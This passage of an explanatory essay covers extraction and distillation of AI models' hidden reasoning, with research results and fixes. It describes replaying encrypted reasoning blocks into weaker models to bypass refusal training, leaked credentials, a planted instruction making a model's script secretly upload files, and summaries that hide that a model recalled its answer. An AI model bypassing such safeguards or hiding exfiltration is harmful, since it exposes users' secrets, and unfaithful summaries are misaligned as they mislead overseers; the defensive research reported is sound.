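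Reasoning rebuilt from a correct answer can mislead anyone who wants to know what the model did. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school math problems for which software can check every step. As the problems required longer reasoning, the share of correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% to 31.6%. Someone who rebuilt those invalid traces from the correct answers would probably get many valid derivations and would never learn that the originals contained mistakes.

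Rebuilt traces also copy the surrogate's style, which may differ from the target's. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries suggest that its real traces are typically about 2,500 tokens long, less than half the average for R1. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) obtained reasoning text from the newer GPT-6 Astra and found that it was terse and skipped elementary steps. An inversion model that learned from R1 would write much longer, chattier traces.

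Outsiders could measure these differences if they had real traces from closed models. Panfilov and colleagues obtained some from Claude and found that the summaries customers see were about a fifth as long as the traces and didn't always match the reasoning in them. A trace rebuilt from a mistaken summary is likely to repeat the mistake, and the answer may not reveal it.

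## Can the exact hidden reasoning be extracted?

For part of 2026, outsiders could read the exact reasoning of some closed models without having to reconstruct it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sending customers the real traces in encrypted blocks, and a design flaw let outsiders use the companies' own models to turn those blocks back into readable text. The companies have since blocked this method, but there were others.

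### Why customers hold the encrypted trace

A model that is fixing a bug rarely finishes in one step. It reasons about the fault, outputs an instruction for the customer's software to run a test, and stops. The software then sends the test result to the provider in a new request. Because the provider's servers may have kept nothing from the previous request, the software sends the whole conversation each time, including the reasoning trace. Without the trace, the model would have to redo the reasoning that led to the test.

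The provider could store the trace, but it would need a database of every customer's unfinished work. Sending the trace to the customer avoids that, and encrypting it keeps the customer from reading it.

The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes how these blocks look from outside. The core of each is a random-looking string whose length increases with the amount of reasoning. If a customer changes the string and sends it back, the service returns an error. Both observations suggest authenticated encryption, which is meant to keep a text secret and expose any tampering.

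It works roughly as follows. The provider scrambles the trace into a ciphertext C with a secret key, adds a readable header A (for example, the model's name and a version number), and computes a short tag

T = MAC(key, A, C).

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that nobody can compute without the key. When the block comes back, the provider recomputes the tag and rejects the block if the result doesn't match the original tag. A customer can't read C, and can't alter it or the header without making the tag wrong.

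But a correct tag proves only that the provider once made the block. To tie the block to a particular conversation and customer, the provider must include information about both when it computes the tag.

### Blocks that worked in the wrong conversation

The providers apparently didn't include them. In May 2026, Matthew Green reported that customers could send blocks back out of order or in a different session. Panfilov and colleagues, who recount this, say the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. In early July, Panfilov's team found that blocks also worked across different customers' accounts and across models from the same company, and inferred that each company used a single key for all its blocks.

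Letting one model accept another's blocks is useful because a customer can then switch to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation. It is also risky, because companies train their strongest models carefully to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and do less of this with small, cheap ones. A small model that received a strong model's block treated the contents as its own earlier reasoning, and Panfilov and colleagues could get it to write them out. This bypassed the strong model's training to refuse, and it didn't require breaking the encryption because the provider's own system decrypted the block for the small model, as designed.

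Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed the reasoning of the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 in this way, and Panfilov and colleagues had similar success with OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI's small model was more resistant and needed more varied attempts. But no other Claude model they tested would work with blocks from Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic could evidently stop one model from using another's blocks when it chose to.

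Panfilov and colleagues estimated that converting 10,000 long traces with Haiku would cost about $720, excluding the cost of generating the traces. An attacker could avoid that extra cost by using blocks that other people had published. The strong model would then receive no suspicious requests, so a provider watching only that model wouldn't notice the attack.

### Is the extracted text the real trace?

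A language model that writes out a hidden text may skip lines, correct mistakes or invent passages. Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with, so they used the token counts that providers report for billing. They gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, extracted the traces, and had the original model's service count the tokens in the extracted text. For most problems, this count was close to the one reported for billing.

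That makes it unlikely that the whole trace was invented. Some problems take far more reasoning than others, and a small model making up a trace could not reliably match the real one's length. But a similar length doesn't prove that the words are right. A sentence-by-sentence paraphrase could have almost the same length, and so could a copy with every number changed. An invented paragraph can also make up for the length of a skipped one. Finally, the comparison assumes that the counts are reported honestly.

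Better evidence comes from session logs that developers had published online. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these logs from GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code and models. The logs contained 315,320 encrypted blocks. The extracted text included 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give a program access to a paid service. A language model labeled these items, so the totals are approximate.

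In a wider count of 704 sensitive items from real users' sessions, 64 were entirely absent from the visible chat. The other 640 must have appeared there in some form, and these support the fidelity of the extracted text. In the basic method Panfilov and colleagues describe, the small model received only the block and not the chat around it. It might guess a common name but not a long random key, so if it wrote out a key that also appears in the chat, it must have read the key in the hidden trace. Such matches don't guarantee that every other line is accurate. Checking that would require the original traces, which only the providers have.

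### What the published logs gave away

Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but sessions averaged 47 blocks, so 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. The items from real users included 62 keys for online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

Many of these people had probably tried to be careful. Panfilov and colleagues found that leaks often happened when a user asked the model to clean up a session before sharing it, because the model listed the sensitive items in its hidden reasoning to decide what to remove. In one case, GPT-5.2 Codex recalled the exact keys it had to delete from a project before publication. The user could then check that the visible text was clean and publish it with a block that still contained the keys. Software that searches for secrets can't read the block, so it couldn't detect them. The only safe choice was to delete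 the block, and a user who had already published one would be wise to replace any password the model had seen.

The 64 items missing from the visible chats may have this origin. The users may have removed them before sharing the text, or the model may have taken them from its stored memory of earlier conversations.

Blocks could also carry unwanted instructions into other conversations, because authenticated encryption protected the text from changes but didn't stop anyone from moving it. Panfilov and colleagues had one OpenAI model reason about an instruction to send copies of presentations to an outside server, then put the resulting block into an unrelated conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked for a short script to edit a slide, the script it wrote also uploaded the file. Someone who resumed a stranger's published session could therefore have loaded an instruction that neither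 they nor their security software could see.

### Comparing summaries with traces

Customers who can't read a trace rely on its summary. With extracted traces, outsiders could check some summaries against the original text. Of 18 traces extracted from Opus 4.8, 9 reportedly stated the answer before deriving it.

Panfilov and colleagues print one example, a pentagon problem from a 2025 American mathematics contest. In the summary, the model applies the law of cosines, notices two right triangles and sets up coordinates. In the extracted trace, the model first recognizes the problem as a known one and gives the correct answer, 60. It then begins to calculate, but soon stops to try to recall the published solution.

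The calculations in the summary aren't made up, since some of them also appear in the trace. But a reader of the summary would think the model had worked out the answer, when it had probably remembered it. That matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model on a new problem. The summary is only a fifth as long as the trace, and it leaves out the one line that changes how the rest should be read. The contest problem had been public for more than a year, so this may happen less often with questions the model has never seen.

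OpenAI's traces could also be hard to follow. In one test, GPT-5 was told to think in depth about an obscure chemistry topic and reply only "Ready". The extracted trace matched the reported token count, but it consisted of clipped, ungrammatical notes. Panfilov and colleagues found such text more often in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini. A fluent summary of these notes may make the reasoning look clearer than it was.

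### Getting a model to reason in the open

Luo and colleagues avoided the encrypted blocks. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it as low as possible, and gave the models a separate place to write their working that the researchers could read. This produces a new trace instead of recovering the hidden one. The hidden trace can be seen as one sample from the many a model might write for a question, and the new trace as another sample, possibly from a slightly different set.

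The researchers compared scores to test whether visible working helped the models as much as their built-in, hidden reasoning. On 80 competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.0% with no reasoning, 97.5% with built-in reasoning and 91.3% with visible working. Opus 4.8 scored 72.5%, 86.3% and 85.0% in the same order. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Opus scored 24%, 33% and 27%, so visible working gave it only a third of the improvement that built-in reasoning did.

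Luo and colleagues also tried the method on two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, whose real traces they could read. The visible working shared much of its vocabulary and rough structure with those traces. They couldn't make this comparison for the closed models, so those results describe how the models reason when they have to show their reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's working was the shortest, and standard file-compression software could shrink it the least, which means it contained little repetition. Astra went through the same kinds of steps as the other models, such as planning and checking, but it chose an approach early and seldom changed it. In one algebra problem, Opus wrote five lines to show that three numbers add up to 3. Astra used one line to subtract one equation from another, give the factored result and state the sum.

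One doubt applies only to Astra. Its built-in reasoning can't be switched off completely, so some of the steps missing from its visible working may have taken place in the hidden trace. However, Luo and colleagues note that OpenAI's analysis also found that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words.

When Luo and colleagues gave Astra's short working to other models, strong ones used it with little loss, but weaker ones sometimes failed to give an answer already written in it. Even the exact trace of a very capable model may therefore be poor training data for a small student model.

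### The July 2026 campaign

Other people were already using the flaw in the encrypted blocks while researchers were testing it. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), a CyberScoop news report, gives OpenAI's account. The company first saw a little suspicious activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

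The operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and got the model to write it out there. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or access stored conversations. That fits the account by Panfilov and colleagues, in which the provider's own system decrypts the reasoning.

On the two busiest days, users sent an average of four prompts each. So few requests from one account would look harmless, and the pattern would be visible only across thousands of accounts. If most of the 16,000 prompts succeeded, they would have produced more traces than the 10,000 examples Zhang and colleagues used to train their student models. OpenAI's published figures don't include the number of successful prompts.

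OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, were behind a "core cluster" of the activity. It wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. According to Johnson, OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and said it was withholding further details for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article contains no reply.

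Anthropic had accused Moonshot of something similar in February and disclosed somewhat more of its evidence, saying that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Accusations from two separate companies carry more weight than one, but both companies compete with Moonshot, and outsiders can't check either accusation from what has been published.

### Did Kimi-K3 learn from Claude's traces?

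Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of copying in the models themselves. They took the first 1% of an extracted Opus 4.8 trace, often fewer than ten tokens, and used it to begin the reasoning of Kimi-K3, Moonshot's open model. Kimi-K3 then wrote the rest of the trace and the whole reply on its own. The researchers measured how many words and short phrases the start of its reply shared with Opus's reply to the same question.

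| Model and source of the opening words | Subject | Overlap without them | Overlap with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3, from Opus 4.8 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi-K3, from Opus 4.8 | Other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling, from Opus 4.8 | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling, from Opus 4.8 | Other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi-K3, from Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.337 | 0.359 |
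| Kimi-K3, from Inkling | Other subjects | 0.263 | 0.272 |

The overlap rose on 29 of the 30 questions for Kimi-K3. It hardly changed for Inkling, another open model, or for Kimi-K3 when the opening words came from Inkling. In one geometry problem, the four words "This is a known" were enough to make Kimi-K3's reply begin with the same heading and steps as Opus's.

In other tests, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2, also a Chinese open model, predicted the text of extracted Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol traces much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. When given a few words from Opus, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 also reasoned in a style closer to Opus's.

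These results would make sense if Moonshot had trained Kimi-K3 on Claude's hidden reasoning, but there are other possible explanations. Many of Claude's visible replies are online, and a model trained on them could learn their style without being trained on hidden traces. Anthropic's service also returned full traces before Claude 4, so some of Claude's older reasoning may be in circulation. The opening words may also just change the register. Kimi-K3 normally reasons in clipped notes, and a start in full sentences may lead it to write a more formal solution, with headings like Claude's. The control with Inkling's words doesn't rule this out, because they may not have changed the register as much.

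Panfilov and colleagues say that their tests can't establish distillation, because they used few questions, their extracted traces may contain errors, and they didn't control how the companies hosting the open models ran them. The July campaign is also an unlikely source. Moonshot's paper on Kimi-K3 dates from the same month, so traces taken from OpenAI in late July would have come too late to shape that model.

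### Repairing the blocks

Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the providers, who acknowledged the report. The same attacks stopped working by August. OpenAI said it had fixed the bug that let users decrypt one conversation's reasoning in another. It also banned the accounts involved and tightened its controls on new ones.

The paper proposes several repairs, and most of them cost the customer or the provider some convenience.

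| Repair | What it stops | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep traces on the provider's servers and give the customer a random reference number | Copying blocks at all | More storage and a more complex service |
| Include the customer's account in the tag | Reading blocks from other people's logs | Customers can still misuse their own blocks |
| Include the conversation and the previous trace in the tag | Moving a single block to a new conversation | Harder to shorten or branch a conversation |
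| Accept a block only from the model that wrote it | Using a weaker model to read it | Customers can't carry reasoning over to a cheaper model |
| Retire the old keys | Reading blocks that are already public | Old sessions can't resume normally |

To tie a block to its conversation, Panfilov and colleagues would put a fingerprint of its origin into the data that the tag protects:

fingerprint = H(user, session, H(previous trace, s₂), s₁).

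H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes completely if the text changes at all, and s₁ and s₂ are extra random values. If someone moves the block to another account or conversation, the fingerprint no longer matches and the service rejects the block. An attacker could still replay an entire conversation in its original order, but that takes much more work than copying one block and is easier for the provider to trace.

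OpenAI's later models have a protection of this kind. According to O'Shei, if someone edits an earlier message, the service now discards all the reasoning that came after it. Separate software also scans the instructions that a model sends to outside programs, in case the model has copied its reasoning into them. Those instructions also reach the customer's computer, so a filter on replies alone would miss any reasoning they contain.

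### How much did the repairs help?

In internal tests, OpenAI attacked its own models to try to extract reasoning from earlier requests. The attacks succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

OpenAI had stopped the July campaign well before September, so it is surprising that more than half of the attacks on its new model still worked. Unless the test left out the repairs to the blocks, attackers must have had other ways to get a model to repeat its earlier reasoning. In October 2026, the security company Xint also published a disclosure about extracting hidden reasoning.

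When the success rate falls from 54% to 0.2%, a copier who needs traces in bulk would get about 32 from 16,000 attempts instead of about 8,600. For someone who wants one particular trace, about 350 attempts would give even odds of success if each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance. OpenAI might well ban the account first, and some traces may be harder to extract than others. The 0.2% figure also covers only the attacks that OpenAI thought to try, and people who know about the new defenses will design attacks around them.

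A second test tried to extract reasoning from the request the model was still answering. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news item, puts the success rate at 22.9% before the new defenses and 0.9% after, in tests with six attacking models. If those figures are right, this kind of extraction is now the easier one, and changes to the blocks do not prevent it. The trace is in the model's context while it writes the reply, so the model may copy some of it before any block exists.

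### What no repair to the blocks can hide

The portability of the blocks was an ordinary security flaw that providers could fix without making the models' answers less useful. It is harder to stop a model from disclosing a trace that it can read. Panfilov and colleagues point out that whichever model continues a conversation must receive the earlier reasoning decrypted. They therefore consider the blocks only "semi-hidden", however good the encryption is. Training and filters can make disclosure rare, but nobody has shown that they can rule it out.

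A provider could delete each trace as soon as the model has replied, which is already an option with some models. This would leave no old traces to extract, but the model would start every turn without its earlier reasoning, which the blocks were meant to preserve.

None of these measures changes what the reply reveals. GPT-5's reply, "Ready", contained nothing about the chemistry in its trace, so securing the block would have kept that chemistry secret. But when the reply is a complete proof, the provider could hide the argument only by giving the customer a less complete answer.

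## Does a copier need the real reasoning?

Extracting exact traces takes effort and now seldom works, so it matters how much they would help a copier build a better model. In 2023 the evidence suggested that public answers alone would not be enough.

### Copying style without skill

In 2023, many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's replies. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that this improved the models' style and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who rated the models' replies often did not notice these weaknesses.

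Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by building a stronger base model, which is a network trained on a huge amount of text but not trained further. They added that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the behavior of the other's finished model.

Reasoning traces show a student model how to find new answers, which a bare answer doesn't, and the Frontier Model Forum calls them a prime target for copiers. The trace-inversion experiments fit this view, since training on answers alone made both students worse at competition mathematics.

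But those experiments tested the student immediately after distillation. According to Javaheri and colleagues, all earlier studies of distillation attacks did the same, although serious developers rarely stop training at that point. DeepSeek, for example, used three rounds of distillation and reinforcement learning to make R1.

### Practice with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs questions whose answers software can check. The student writes several solutions to a math problem, supplying all the reasoning itself. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely.

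Reinforcing a student model's correct solutions only works if the student sometimes produces one. A student that solves a problem one time in 50 has about a 15% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If it solves the problem one time in 100,000, the chance is less than one in 10,000, so there will almost never be a correct solution to reinforce.

Researchers measure this potential with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

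pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Imagine a student who always solves the same half of the problems on a test and never solves the rest. This student scores 50% whether given one attempt at each problem or 128. Another student has a one-in-ten chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and so scores only 10% with one attempt but nearly 100% with 128. The first student would do better on an ordinary test, but the second has far more to gain from reinforcement learning.

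Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question and found that distillation tends to produce the second kind of student. When k was large, distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning usually improved single-attempt accuracy more. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy. The table gives average percentage scores on three sets of math problems. The teacher was an open model, Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, for every student except the smallest, which had a smaller teacher.

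| Student | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

Distilling before reinforcement learning raised the Gemma and Llama students' scores by more than six points over reinforcement learning alone. It added at most 1.3 points for the Qwen students, so a copier training a Qwen student would have gained very little from the teacher.

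Distillation beat reinforcement learning for only one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This model tends to write a Python program and then make up the program's output. The invented output is often right, so reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. The teacher's traces contained no programs, so distillation removed the habit.

### Why distillation widens and practice narrows

The difference comes from what each method penalizes. Let p_t(x) be the probability that the teacher writes solution x, and p_s(x) the probability that the student does. Distillation minimizes

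Σ p_t(x) log(p_t(x)/p_s(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible solutions. A term becomes very large if the teacher often writes a solution that the student almost never writes. The student therefore has to give some probability to everything the teacher does, and while spreading itself so widely it also makes more mistakes.

Javaheri and colleagues prove that one form of reinforcement learning, which includes a bonus for variety, amounts to minimizing the same expression with the roles reversed:

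Σ p_s(x) log(p_s(x)/p_t(x)).

Here p_t describes an imaginary perfect teacher that strongly favors all correct solutions equally. Solutions that the student never writes add nothing to this sum. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, the teacher uses each half the time, and the student uses only one. The first sum is then infinite, but the second is log 2, about 0.69. Reinforcement learning therefore lets a student settle on one method and become reliable at it.

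Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation of the pass@k results speculative. The practical advice in *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* doesn't depend on it. A provider testing a defense should measure how many problems the student can solve when given many attempts, because that indicates how much the student could improve with later reinforcement learning.

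### Expanding summaries with a weak model

Approximate traces may be good enough if distillation only has to give the student a rough outline of methods it lacks. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as an "expander". It receives a question and a correct summarized solution, and writes out the full working as if it were solving the problem for the first time. Every intermediate value has to match the summary. Unlike the model used in trace inversion, the expander needs no training.

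They began with the open Qwen teacher, whose real traces they could use for comparison. Another model summarized each trace, and the expander turned the summary back into a full trace. They trained a Llama-3.2-3B student on these expanded traces, then with reinforcement learning. They later repeated both stages with harder questions. The scores below are percentages. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and the other two tests are harder.

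| Training of the Llama student | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Distillation on full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Distillation on expanded summaries | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| Full traces, after the second round | 48.4 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
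| Expanded summaries, after the second round | 49.0 | 23.5 | 20.6 |

On the two harder tests, full traces led by two to three points after distillation. After reinforcement learning, they were one point ahead on Minerva Math and nearly two points behind on MATH500. On GSM8K, the gap grew from 9 points to 12, and the student with expanded summaries did worse than one that had never seen the teacher's work. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably leave GSM8K out of their main comparison because attackers would care about hard problems, but the gap closed only on the harder tests.

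In the second round, the gap on GSM8K disappeared, and full traces led again on the harder tests, by 2.6 and 1.8 points. The 1.8-point lead, on MATH500, amounts to nine problems and could easily be chance. Still, a small advantage for real traces may reappear as the training questions get harder.

Javaheri and colleagues then used the expander on summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For comparison, they extracted the real traces of Claude and GPT-5 mini from encrypted blocks through Microsoft's Azure service, where the flaw still existed. More than 99% of the extracted traces matched the length the provider reported. After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries did about as well on the harder tests as students trained on the extracted traces. The researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already fixed the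 flaw.

In a further test with the open teacher, the expander solved the problems without summaries. Its traces gave the student no advantage over reinforcement learning alone, so the useful information must have come from the summaries. In a second test, training directly on the summaries didn't help either once reinforcement learning was over. The student needed training text with the steps written out in full, though the steps didn't have to be the teacher's own.

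### How far the result reaches

The students had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics. In practice, the evidence comes from a single student model. The Qwen students scored the same whether they had trained on full traces, expanded summaries or nothing from the teacher, and the Gemma and Falcon models that Javaheri and colleagues tried were too weak for the attack to work.

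The problems were also easy for the closed models. Claude's extracted traces had a median length of 175 tokens, and a summary can hold most of an argument that short. One question asks in how many orders someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas over a week. GPT-5 mini's summary contains the formula, 7!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 5040/24 = 210, and a second method that confirms it, so the trace can hardly have contained anything else worth learning.

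### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI published a result in November 2026 that suggests the opposite. According to 日本時事新聞, a teacher model of roughly GPT-6 Astra's ability worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that customers would see and another on the exact traces, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro also tests security skills. The scores are percentages for the most reasoning OpenAI allowed, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count.

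| Test | Stage | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student with exact traces scored higher every time. After reinforcement learning, its lead shrank from about 12 points to 8 on SEC-bench Pro but grew from about 6 to 10 on ExploitBench.

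The order changed when OpenAI limited the students to about 16,000 tokens. On ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the one trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. The second student had probably learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Javaheri and colleagues may have seen the same effect. They tested students with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and a Qwen2.5-7B student fell from 70.0% before training to 54.4% after learning from Qwen3-14B, a newer model that can write very long traces.

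OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that exact traces are valuable, but it published the reversal, which counts against its having chosen only convenient results. It also says it will repeat the test with other students and training methods.

### Why the results might differ

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI didn't expand its summaries. O'Shei describes them as "high-level", and neither published account mentions an expansion step. Javaheri and colleagues found that unexpanded summaries were much worse than full traces. If so, OpenAI tested a weaker attack than a competent copier would use, since the copier could make up much of the difference by expanding the summaries with a small free model.

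The amount of reinforcement learning may also matter. OpenAI used little, but the student with summaries still improved from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro. With more, it might have caught up with the other student. The growing gap on ExploitBench is a reason to doubt this, because some exploits may be too hard for the student with summaries to ever succeed, leaving nothing to reinforce. Pass@k scores for both students would show whether this happened.

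The type of task may also matter. The answer to a math problem often includes the steps that led to it. But a model looking for a software fault may run dozens of commands, misread an error message, and correct the mistake much later. A summary might mention the correction but leave out the clue that prompted it, so an expander would have to make one up. Javaheri and colleagues expect their attack to work on such tasks too, because the customer also sees many intermediate outputs, but they haven't tested it. In Anthropic's comparison on software repair, full traces also beat summaries, which is consistent with OpenAI's result. However, those summaries weren't expanded, so it's unclear whether the task or the missing expansion made the difference.

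OpenAI's student was probably much larger than 3 billion parameters, given its scores. Its size could make real traces matter more, because a larger student can learn more from their details, or less, because it is better at filling in the steps that a summary omits.

Missing expansion and longer tasks seem the most likely causes. There is direct evidence that expansion matters, and a clear reason why long tasks would lose more in a summary. The two probably act together, since expansion can restore nearly everything of value in a 175-token trace but would have to invent most of a 50,000-token one.

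### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could settle much of this by training copies of one student on the same coding and security tasks, giving one copy nothing from the teacher and the others raw summaries, expanded summaries or exact traces. Each copy would then go through reinforcement learning until its score stopped rising. They would measure accuracy and pass@k along the way, with both small and large limits on reasoning length, and repeat each run several times.

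If the student with expanded summaries caught up with the one given exact traces, a copier without the traces would only need more time and computing power. The extra could still be considerable, since reinforcement learning is usually the most expensive part of a model's later training. If the student with summaries leveled off below the other, the traces would contain something that neither summaries nor reinforcement learning could replace. Comparing short tasks with long ones would show whether the gap between the students grows with the length of the trace.

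Researchers can run this experiment without a closed model's hidden traces by using an open model such as DeepSeek's as the teacher, because its real traces are public. Software tests can provide the reward. OpenAI could run the same experiment with its own traces and a good expander.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Summaries and answers may also carry information that no reader would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and trained a student model on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes began to prefer cats too, and answered a question about its favorite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small Qwen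 model.

Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when the teacher and the student had different base models. Their explanation is that two copies of a network represent things with the same weights, so training one to produce the other's numbers also moves its weights closer to the other's overall. The same numbers don't have this effect on a network with different weights. The title of the 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, an efficient training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, it may not occur with other training methods.

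A copier still needs text that shows the skill it wants. A rival company normally starts from its own base model, so it shouldn't expect to absorb a closed model's abilities from unrelated text. The experiments also transferred preferences, which are much simpler than skill at mathematics or programming.

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested a teacher and students from different model families in a more realistic setting. They work for CTGT, which markets AI to the finance industry. Their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched control questions. American open models trained on its financial reasoning got better at finance but became no more censored.

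### What does a closed teacher add?

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on its own outputs, and it scored as well on financial reasoning as one trained with the stronger DeepSeek teacher. For that task, the copier needed neither a better teacher nor a hidden reasoning trace.

Javaheri and colleagues made a similar comparison. After reinforcement learning, the Llama student averaged 29.1% on the three math tests if it had trained on Claude Sonnet 4.6's real traces, 28.8% if it had trained on GPT-5 mini's, and 30.5% if it had trained on traces from the open Qwen teacher. For this student, the reasoning the two companies were hiding was no more useful than traces anyone could generate with a free model of 14 billion parameters.

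Developers already take advantage of this. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open models, and that the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 learned from both open and closed models.

A closed teacher helps a student most when it can solve problems that no open model can. Distillation can then get the student to solve such problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning can train it to solve them reliably. OpenAI's security tasks are closer to this situation than grade-school mathematics is, and exact traces had a clear advantage on them. The operators of the July 2026 campaign went after OpenAI's protected reasoning when they could have collected ordinary answers, so they evidently believed the advantage was worth pursuing.

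Even on hard problems, a copier can use a closed model without collecting any of its reasoning. Anthropic has reported that attackers used a closed model to grade their own model's answers during reinforcement learning. The grader only has to return a score, and this method is most useful for work that software can't check, such as an essay or a legal argument. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers from using its models to grade, rank or select data when the aim is to build a competing model.

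## Can outputs be made useful to readers but useless for copying?

A provider can't hide answers from its customers, but it could change how its model writes so that customers can still use the text while a student model trained on it learns little. If that worked well, providers could show full reasoning traces again.

### Choosing tokens that teach badly

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how each token is drawn. Normally the draw depends only on the teacher's probabilities, but this method also favors tokens that would harm a student model trained on them.

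The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on some task, such as a set of math problems, where a higher loss means worse performance. If training the proxy for one tiny step to make a particular token more likely raises ℓ, that token is bad training material, and the provider wants its model to produce it more often.

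Testing every token in this way would take far too long, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the test would start again at each position. But for a tiny step, the change in ℓ is proportional to

⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p(token)⟩,

the inner product of two gradients. The first is the change in the proxy's weights that raises the loss fastest, and the second is the change that makes the token more likely fastest. An inner product is the same in either order. So instead of making the token more likely and measuring the loss, the provider can raise the loss and measure how much more likely the token becomes.

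The provider does this by preparing a slightly worse copy of the proxy, whose weights differ from the original's by a small multiple ε of ∇ℓ. At each position, both versions compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and every token gets the score

Δ = (log p_worse − log p_proxy)/ε.

The score is positive if the token is more likely under the worse copy. The software then draws each token with probability proportional to

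exp(log p_teacher/τ + λΔ),

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and τ is 1. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, their probabilities become 36% and 64%. A larger λ does more harm to students but also leads the teacher away from its own best choices.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. The teacher could still solve 70% of math problems, but training on its traces left the student worse than before. Raising the sampling temperature enough to do the same harm cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

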